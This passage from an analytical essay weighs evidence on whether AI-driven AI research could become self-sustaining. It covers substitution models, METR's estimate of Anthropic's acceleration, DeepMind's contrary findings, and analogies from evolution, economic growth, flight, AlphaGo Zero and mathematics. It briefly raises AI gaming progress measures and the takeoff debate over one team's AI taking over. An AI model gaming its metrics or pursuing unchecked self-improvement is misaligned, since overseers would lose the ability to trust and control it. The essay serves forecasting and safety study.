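| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The ceiling in the third row illustrates the bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu prove that if $\sigma$ is below 1, growth on fixed chips is explosive only if the direct effect of algorithms on discovery is above 1. If that effect were above 1, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition no longer depends on chips, and the software loop needs only high enough returns for growth to be explosive.

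They tried to measure $\sigma$ using 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over the period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should respond by buying far more computing per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should not. This simple comparison put $\sigma$ at 2.58, so labour and computing looked like good substitutes.

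Because models were growing over the same decade, Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need a certain number of experiments near the size of the largest model, rather than a certain amount of computation. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to the cost of a researcher. Companies nevertheless shifted their spending towards computing, as people do when they can't replace something whose price has risen. Under this assumption, $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in the bottom row of the table.

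One small change to the model therefore reverses the answer. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The data are better for the first, but if it were correct, taking account of model size should not have changed the result. Both versions also rest on the very crude assumption that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training in every year, which comes from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that the number of full-size experiments, the quantity that is supposed to matter in the second version, never varies. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments and other training. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that later paper, which describes their earlier results as inconclusive.

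The strength of the feedback depends heavily on how far researchers can trust small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the full compute gives a reliable answer, a company can do a thousand times as many runs. AI that was better than people at predicting large results from small ones would ease the compute bottleneck without more chips. But much of the transformer's advantage over earlier networks showed up only at scale, and a company that tested such an idea only in small runs would underrate it.

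### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues get round part of this problem by measuring the loop in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

$$r \;\times\; \varepsilon_{R,C} \;\times\; \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much AI's capability increases as algorithms improve. The available estimates for the other two terms imply that acceleration sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

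At the threshold, each index point raises productivity by 15 per cent, so five points double it ($1.15^5 \approx 2.0$). Doubling research effort eventually puts the index five points higher than it would have been, and those five points double the effort again. The estimate of the actual figure, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, five points raise productivity by only 54 per cent. That increase adds another 3.1 points, which lead to another 1.9, and the whole series adds up to about 13 points, so the feedback gives a substantial boost but doesn't sustain itself.

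Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and both the 15 and the 9 could easily be wrong. They also find ample evidence that the 9 per cent has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The model also assumes a fixed supply of chips, when companies are in fact adding more. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, and much of this money buys more computing. Combined growth could rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic makes up a growing share of the total.

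### How much AI helps Anthropic's researchers

The 9 per cent comes from engineers' impressions, and better evidence is hard to get. Anthropic has published more figures than most companies. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems. It also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest, least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and less than a year later Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

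None of these is a measure of research progress. Code that a model can speed up 52-fold must have been very inefficient, and a company's real training code isn't that inefficient. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

METR's Kwa (2026) nevertheless tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code would imply. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times the code would mean eight times the research. In practice, people write more code partly because it has become easier to produce, so the gain is smaller. Kwa found that under several standard economic models the gain would still be more than twofold if the new code was as good as the old. That is a big assumption given Anthropic's own warning, and others at METR disagree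 with the conclusion.

Saying that AI makes staff "twice as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* clearly defines one measure, which it calls serial labour acceleration. AI gives a company a fourfold acceleration if the company would be equally well off with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour, at everything from coding to meetings. The essay called a figure as high as four very unlikely in April 2026.

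In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a finished model further training) run faster. They randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer one, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey of people's impressions. But the study was a pilot, and the task was close to ideal for AI because anyone can check the result by timing the script. The study also compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

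### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used Anthropic's data to try to measure directly how much AI was speeding up the company's progress, rather than how much it helped each researcher. METR, which took no payment, assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

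Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old rate. Scores on Anthropic's AECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

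Scores for Anthropic's released models had looked more like a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this reading is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and several models well above the old trend line are much less likely to be a fluke than one.

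The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is spread give anything from 1.1 times the old rate, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look bigger. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration smaller than it looks, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would not.

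METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026, but that other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. This suggests that smaller experiments had been limited more by labour than by chips.

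So far the feedback depends mostly on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them, though researchers had seen signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to premise 4, but only over a short period.

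According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover the details of bottlenecks and the estimates of algorithmic progress, both of which are needed to model self-sustaining acceleration. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a judgment that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's own staff also disagreed about AI's share.

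There is some reason to take METR's judgment seriously. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's figures also support that judgment. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

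### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If progress has doubled, AI must be making the researchers considerably more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster in three steps. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Algorithms are only part of progress, because training computation also grows and AI has not sped up its growth. If algorithms supplied a share $s$ of the old progress, they must now improve $k$ times as fast for the total to double:

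$$k\,s + (1 - s) = 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

$k$ is 3 if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

Producing better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combine as in the second row of the table above, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

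Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staying at double speed therefore takes more labour each month, and since the number of researchers is growing only at its old rate, AI has to supply the rest. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary gain is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. That is worth more than a team of ten, since teams have to divide the work and coordinate.

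Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, estimating an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. People are bad at judging how much a tool helps them, so the two figures may agree partly by luck.

The second step is the weakest. If labour and experiments were complements with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, and if $\sigma$ were zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, extra labour would not increase it at all. METR's finding, if it is right, therefore counts against strong complementarity, unless Anthropic also greatly increased the computing it used for experiments.

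Karthik Tadepalli thinks it probably did. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them with. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

To make progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, labour ($L$) must rise 5.3-fold. If computing ($K$) rises by the same factor as labour, each needs to rise only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. This is a plausible alternative, but he infers the extra computing from the incentive to buy it and does not measure it. METR ruled out computing used for training as the cause, but that does not rule out computing used for experiments. If Anthropic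 bought the extra chips because AI was useful, they are arguably part of the feedback too, though a chip shortage could interrupt that part.

Cotra also argues that the gains could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This would take more than a tenfold gain in labour productivity. Two years' progress at the old rate is about 27 points on Anthropic's index. If labour became ten times as productive over those 27 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. That matches Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and is well below their 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison is crude, because the two indexes use different scales and an average over the year hides any recent rise. But it shows that a company can move at twice its old speed, mostly because of AI, without its acceleration being self-sustaining.

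### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind's findings, published in October 2026, seem to contradict METR's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing and investment in the organisation.

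Yet in an interview released on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress takes more and more research effort, and AI may be supplying part of the increase. The graph would then show a straight line, and AI would still be a major reason it hadn't flattened. This is Cotra's third step applied to a company whose progress is steady rather than accelerating.

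DeepMind's and METR's results can both be correct, since they cover different companies and use different indexes and starting points. A company that had been behind on coding agents, or that used them less in research, would see less acceleration. But if AI had already made research labour ten times as productive wherever people used it well, a rival with comparable models should show some sign of it. DeepMind's steady trend is a good reason not to treat the Anthropic figures as a measure of the whole industry.

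### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. These are close to the "narrow" capabilities that drive the feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model. The "broad" capabilities that matter to the economy will accelerate too only if the gains from better algorithms keep carrying over to them. Those gains might carry over less and less, for instance because other kinds of work produce too little data for AI to learn from.

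There is some evidence of a gap between AI systems' benchmark scores and their performance at real work. The models at the top of Epoch's index in late 2026 still fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee, and AI systems designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A sceptic who looks at ordinary jobs and a METR researcher who looks at Anthropic's benchmark scores can therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving even if both have their facts right.

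But AI research contains both kinds of work. Making training code faster is a narrow task that software can check. Deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of computing is a broader task, and it is hard to check because the result arrives late and often has several explanations. Cunningham and colleagues list AI's "lack of taste" in such decisions among the possible human bottlenecks. If it persists, AI will keep speeding up the checkable parts of research until nearly all the remaining time goes into judgment, and the gains will level off. If a researcher spends a fifth of the working week on decisions that AI can't help with, AI can make that researcher at most five times as fast.

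Cotra's tenfold figure would mean that at most a tenth of the work falls in that category. The experiment on the fine-tuning script can't test this, because it gave participants a goal and a clear way to measure success. In a harder trial, researchers would choose their own projects, with and without the best internal models, and the outcome would be the number of improvements that ended up in the next model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish a similar measure, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and consider this feasible.

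## Historical analogies and what they can show

Direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research covers little more than a year and only a few companies, so people also argue from older cases in which something improved or grew very quickly. Such a comparison supports a prediction only if the same cause is at work in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) attributes a test for analogies to the philosopher Mary Hesse. In 1966 Hesse required that the features two cases share be causally linked to the feature being inferred, and that the cases have no known essential differences, so counting similarities is not enough. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, but he did not know which of these features, if any, life depends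 on.

According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that lightning would also be drawn to pointed metal rods. He was right, though he didn't know why points attract electricity. But he used the list to justify an experiment, which then settled the matter. Nobody can run a trial intelligence explosion to test an analogy, so a forecast based on an analogy needs a causal account.

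### Human brains

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived six or seven million years ago and probably had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Ours is three to four times as large. Humans have developed the technology to land on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. If the larger brain explains this difference, AI could make a similar leap soon. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network with four times as many parameters also needs four times as much text, and so 16 times the computation. Training computation has recently grown fourfold a year, at which rate a 16-fold increase takes two years.

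Cell counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel seem to support this argument. She dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of nuclei, counted samples, and estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy among rodents, but only about 11 times as heavy among primates. Humans have more neurons than any other primate, but roughly as many as one would expect in a primate brain of that weight.

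However, a count of neurons doesn't show how they are connected, and comparisons between species depend on which neurons we count. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms. If making an early hominid's brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, natural selection would probably have done it much sooner, because organ size can evolve quickly. Better algorithms also seem to have made extra brain tissue more useful, much as the transformer made extra computation more useful. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better algorithms had only allowed the same thinking with less tissue, hominid brains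 would probably have shrunk, but they grew.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each further gain in intelligence took evolution ten times as long as the last. Random mutation improves designs very inefficiently, yet it turned *Australopithecus* into modern humans within a few million years. He concludes that minds able to redesign themselves should improve much faster. This is an argument for premise 3, that the feedback is strong, but it gives premise 1 little support. Yudkowsky sees almost no way to estimate the chance that computing power alone would set off an explosion.

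*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply. Christiano argues that natural selection was not mainly favouring chimpanzees that made technology, did science or accumulated culture, so it would not be surprising if a few simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at these things. AI developers do train for useful abilities and would normally find such changes early, so he expects no long period in which AI is nearly human but nearly useless.

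This reply depends on developers training for the right things. For years they mostly trained language models to predict text. Once they also began rewarding long chains of reasoning, Epoch AI's capability index rose two to three times as fast. So developers can overlook a fairly simple change with large benefits, although this one made the trend steeper without producing a jump comparable to the gap between chimpanzees and people.

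Other researchers, such as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, give culture most of the credit. People have had brains about as large as ours for some 300,000 years, but technology improved extremely slowly until farming began about 12,000 years ago. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. The decisive change may have been one that let people copy each other well enough for discoveries to accumulate.

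Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden leap in AI. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and culture largely removed that problem for our ancestors. If that caused the jump in human capabilities, the jump depended on an obstacle that AI doesn't face, since a new language model starts by absorbing a large share of what people have written.

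Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that people may be only slightly past the threshold, since they can't transfer a complete skill to each other as copies of an AI might. The printing press also brought large gains long after people could speak and write, so better sharing has helped more than once. That is a fair point, but researchers can now measure how much AI systems gain from sharing what they learn instead of inferring it from fossil evidence.

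The comparison with brains fails as an argument for sudden gains from scale. Our ancestors' brain size, brain design and ability to accumulate knowledge all changed, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes. Human evolution does show that small physical changes can lead to enormous differences in what a species achieves, but those differences took hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

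### Economic growth

Hanson compares AI to the changes that made the whole world economy grow faster. He divides human history into periods, or growth modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time. In round numbers they are:

| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280-fold |
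| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

Another speed-up of 60-fold to 280-fold would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own forecasts are similar. Yudkowsky cites one from 1998 of a month to a year, and by 2008 Hanson had shortened this to between a week and a month.

Two speed-ups are a very small sample, and they had different causes. Farming let far more people live on the same land, while industry replaced muscle with coal and machines. The table by itself therefore gives no reason to expect another speed-up of that size. Hanson also makes a causal argument, based on software copies of human brains, that does not depend on this history. Training a new worker takes decades, but if factories can make computers that do any human job, the workforce can grow as fast as the factories can build them.

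The economist Michael Kremer proposed a single cause for the whole acceleration. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarises his 1993 paper, the growth rate over the past million years was roughly proportional to the size of the population. More people have more ideas, and anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If $A$ is technology and $P$ is population, then

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = gP$$

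where $g$ is how much each person contributes. For most of history, better technology produced more food, and the population grew until people were about as poor as before. In the simplest case population is proportional to technology, so it grows at the same percentage rate:

$$\dot{P} = gP^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{1}{g\,(t^* - t)}$$

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and population becomes infinite at time $t^*$.

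Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and for roughly 10,000 years these regions had little or no contact. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have ended up with more advanced technology. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order, as the theory predicts. Four regions are not many, and they differed in the crops and animals available to them. But this is better evidence of a cause than a curve fitted to population estimates, because it compares places that differed in population size, the supposed cause.

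In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was about 8.3 billion. The curve had fitted well until the 1960s, when the population was about 3.5 billion and growing by 2 per cent a year. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, it would now be nearly 5 per cent a year, but it is below 1 per cent. As people got richer they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth.

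AI could restore that link. A company with better algorithms can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and it will probably want to. The cause Kremer identified would then operate again, with copies of AI systems in place of people. The analogy does not show whether each new idea would make possible enough extra copies to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. The feedback was strong enough for most of history, but it came from ideas such as the plough and the stirrup, and the returns to AI research may be higher or lower.

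Hanson and Kremer fit much the same history with different curves, and only Hanson's changes pace abruptly. The data are too poor to settle which is right. Daniel Kokotajlo searched this history for precedents for a sudden speed-up, relying mostly on the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, which go back to one million BC. For nearly all of that time, nobody recorded any output. One of the candidate precedents, between 1100 and 1300, turned out to be a period when world output fell.

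Hanson also uses history to argue that no single team would take over the world. In his debate with Yudkowsky (Hanson and Yudkowsky), he noted that the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from earlier transitions, mainly because others could copy what worked. His best example of a team that tried to improve its own tools is Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Even with tools decades ahead of their time, it had not become radically more productive. Hanson concluded that tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

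Engelbart's tools helped people write and share their thoughts, but people still did all the thinking. AI systems now do some of the thinking, so the reason he failed may no longer apply. His example still shows that tools can help build better tools while the feedback loop remains very weak.

### Flight

Both sides of the dispute over scale can cite the aeroplane as evidence. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits its invention to understanding, because the Wright brothers and others succeeded when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. An advocate of scale could answer that people had understood wings for decades and were waiting for a light enough engine.

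Engine power alone was not enough for flight. In 1894 Hiram Maxim tested a machine that weighed about three and a half tons and had two 180-horsepower steam engines. It rose from its track for a moment, broke a guard rail and was wrecked. Samuel Langley's aircraft had a 52-horsepower petrol engine and fell into the Potomac River twice in the autumn of 1903. Nine days after the second crash, the Wrights flew with a 12-horsepower engine.

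The Wrights had spent years on gliders, learning how to steer and balance in the air. They had also measured what their wings did. Designers of the time calculated lift as

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

where $S$ is the wing's area, $V$ its speed through the air and $C_L$ a number that depends on its shape and angle. For over a century engineers had set the constant $k$ at 0.005, in units of pounds, square feet and miles per hour. The Wrights' own tests gave about 0.0033. With 510 square feet of wing, a speed of 30 miles an hour and a $C_L$ of 0.5, the old value predicts 1,150 pounds of lift and the new one about 760, barely enough for the 1903 machine and its pilot. In 1901 the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes to find better values of $C_L$.

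The Wright brothers did not know why a curved wing produces as much lift as it does. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky worked out the mathematics between 1902 and 1906, but the Wrights didn't use it. The Wrights' lift formula was fitted to measurements, as a scaling law is, but it had separate terms for the parts they could change, so they could calculate the effect of a larger wing or a faster engine before building either. They also still partly copied birds, since Wilbur Wright got the idea of steering by twisting the wings from watching them.

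Flight therefore supports the modest form of premise 1, that people can build something before they have a theory of it. It counts against simply adding power, because Langley had more than four times as much power as the Wrights but lacked their grasp of control. It doesn't help with the rest of the scaling argument, because aeroplanes don't design other aeroplanes, so the history of flight contains no feedback loop from which to predict one in AI.

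### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone. It started with random moves, whereas the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had started from records of expert games. In each position, AlphaGo Zero used a neural network's guesses to search ahead, and the search usually found a better move than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's chosen move and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

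After three days of playing itself, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger program that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against the strongest earlier version.

Yudkowsky thought this favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. The program got stronger when its developers discarded all the knowledge of openings and tactics that players had built up over centuries. A simple design had passed through the whole range of human ability in a few days. That made it harder to believe that intelligence must consist of a vast stock of separately acquired knowledge, or that progress would slow near the human level.

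Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than anyone can, but these tools combined are still not close to a general intelligence. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed, or even close to the last.

Yudkowsky and Hanson have each since proved partly right. The same architecture, the transformer, works for text, images and computer code, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few general ideas can achieve a lot. But language models acquired their breadth from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated content that Hanson had emphasised and that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

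The program learned so quickly because it could play millions of games against an equally strong opponent, on a perfect simulation of the board, with rules that determined every winner. Where AI has all of these, it is reasonable to predict rapid progress past human ability for the same reason, and some kinds of programming come close. AI research as a whole has no such simulator. Its equivalent of a game is a training run, which can take weeks and may not produce a clear winner.

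AlphaGo Zero was also a real feedback loop: the program's own play trained its next version. Its rating rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, even though the loop kept running. The program could improve its network but not the learning method, which DeepMind's researchers had designed. An AI that improved learning methods might not level off in the same way, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't show that such an AI would keep accelerating, because its own progress slowed.

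### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

The closest comparison is with the same kind of AI's recent progress in mathematics, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026 they were solving minor open problems, and later that year an AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, with Claude, and published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check (Pagel, 2026, *What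 does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

Patel expects the same in AI research. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. He attributes AI's success in mathematics to great persistence and an unusual ability to connect ideas from different fields, applied to problems whose answers can be checked. He argues that this combination is even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and many of their conjectures matter mostly for the theories they inspire, while AI companies only want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models better. The past 15 years of progress in neural networks needed little new theory.

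His example is the transformer. Other researchers had found that attention, the mechanism for comparing distant pieces of text, was useful before the 2017 paper introduced a whole network built around it. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it then.

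Toby Ord makes the main objection in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. Proof is only one part of mathematics, and someone must first choose what to prove. The statements that fit on a single line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that settled one every microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by checking them in order. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to good questions. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this, or that it can open new fields, as the inventors of probability theory did. There are no good tests of either skill, so there is no good way to train AI in them. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, discussed a related difficulty in an interview with Patel. It can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

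Patel quotes Ord but draws the opposite conclusion. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound questions, so an AI researcher may not need that ability either. This reply works for much of AI research, where the question is always whether a change makes the model better. There are far too many possible changes to try them all, but the same is true of proofs, and AI has learned to find good proofs without listing all the others.

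However, AI learned that skill from cheap, reliable feedback, and feedback in AI research is more expensive and less reliable. Checking a formal proof costs little and gives a conclusive result. If one research idea in 1,000 is useful, finding it costs about $1,000 when each check costs a dollar, but about $100 million when each check needs a $100,000 training run. Even after such a run, a small improvement may be hard to tell from chance. The analogy therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which also determines whether chips are a bottleneck.

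*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a different objection, from Cindy Wu, that most of the work lies in defining measures of progress that an AI can't game. Patel suggests several measures, including a model's error on text it has never seen and the time it takes to master an unfamiliar video game. He also reports a study he helped fund, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This makes it more plausible that AI could automate the work. But a model with low error on unseen text may still lack good judgment, and a set of measures can leave out anything that nobody knows how to measure.

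Mathematicians' experience suggests that the parts of their work AI has not automated limit how much it speeds them up. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called OpenAI's ten solutions of August 2026 extraordinarily impressive, but added that if AI were better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, its speed would already have produced a much bigger flood of results. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of only about 50 per cent, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. With a 50 per cent gain, the same work takes two thirds of the time. If that remaining time is spent choosing theorems, organising the argument and understanding it, making the automated steps instantaneous would not help much more.

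That estimate is for one person who wants to understand the result. An AI company doesn't need that understanding as long as the model improves, so its gains could be larger, as Patel argues. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects the gains to come mostly in engineering. He thinks that AI will make experiments far easier to run within a few years, but that the resulting models will not be dramatically different in nature.

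Of the five cases, mathematics comes closest to passing the causal test, because the systems and training methods are the same ones companies now use for AI research. It supports the prediction that AI will quickly take over the parts of that research that are easy to check, perhaps within a year or two of first being useful at them. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would help the next model prove things only by adding a little training data, so AI's progress in mathematics came from people improving the models. Patel's forecast also depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, which the mathematics case doesn't measure.

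## How to judge forecasts of an event without precedent

Much of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what could count as evidence on AI self-improvement, which neither had seen happen. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that had already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky wanted to work out what causes growth and then ask what would happen once AI changed those causes, even if nobody had tested the resulting model.

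### Hammers and hemlock

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was reasoning from surface similarities. Hanson answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that any way of thinking about a thing keeps some features and ignores the rest, and that the right features depend on the purpose. We need a hammer's length, the mass of its head and the energy that goes into the recoil to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask might closely match the hammer as a wall decoration and still be useless for working out how hard the hammer hits. For machine minds, Hanson proposed the concepts economists use to study growth and innovation, because thousands of researchers had spent decades checking them.

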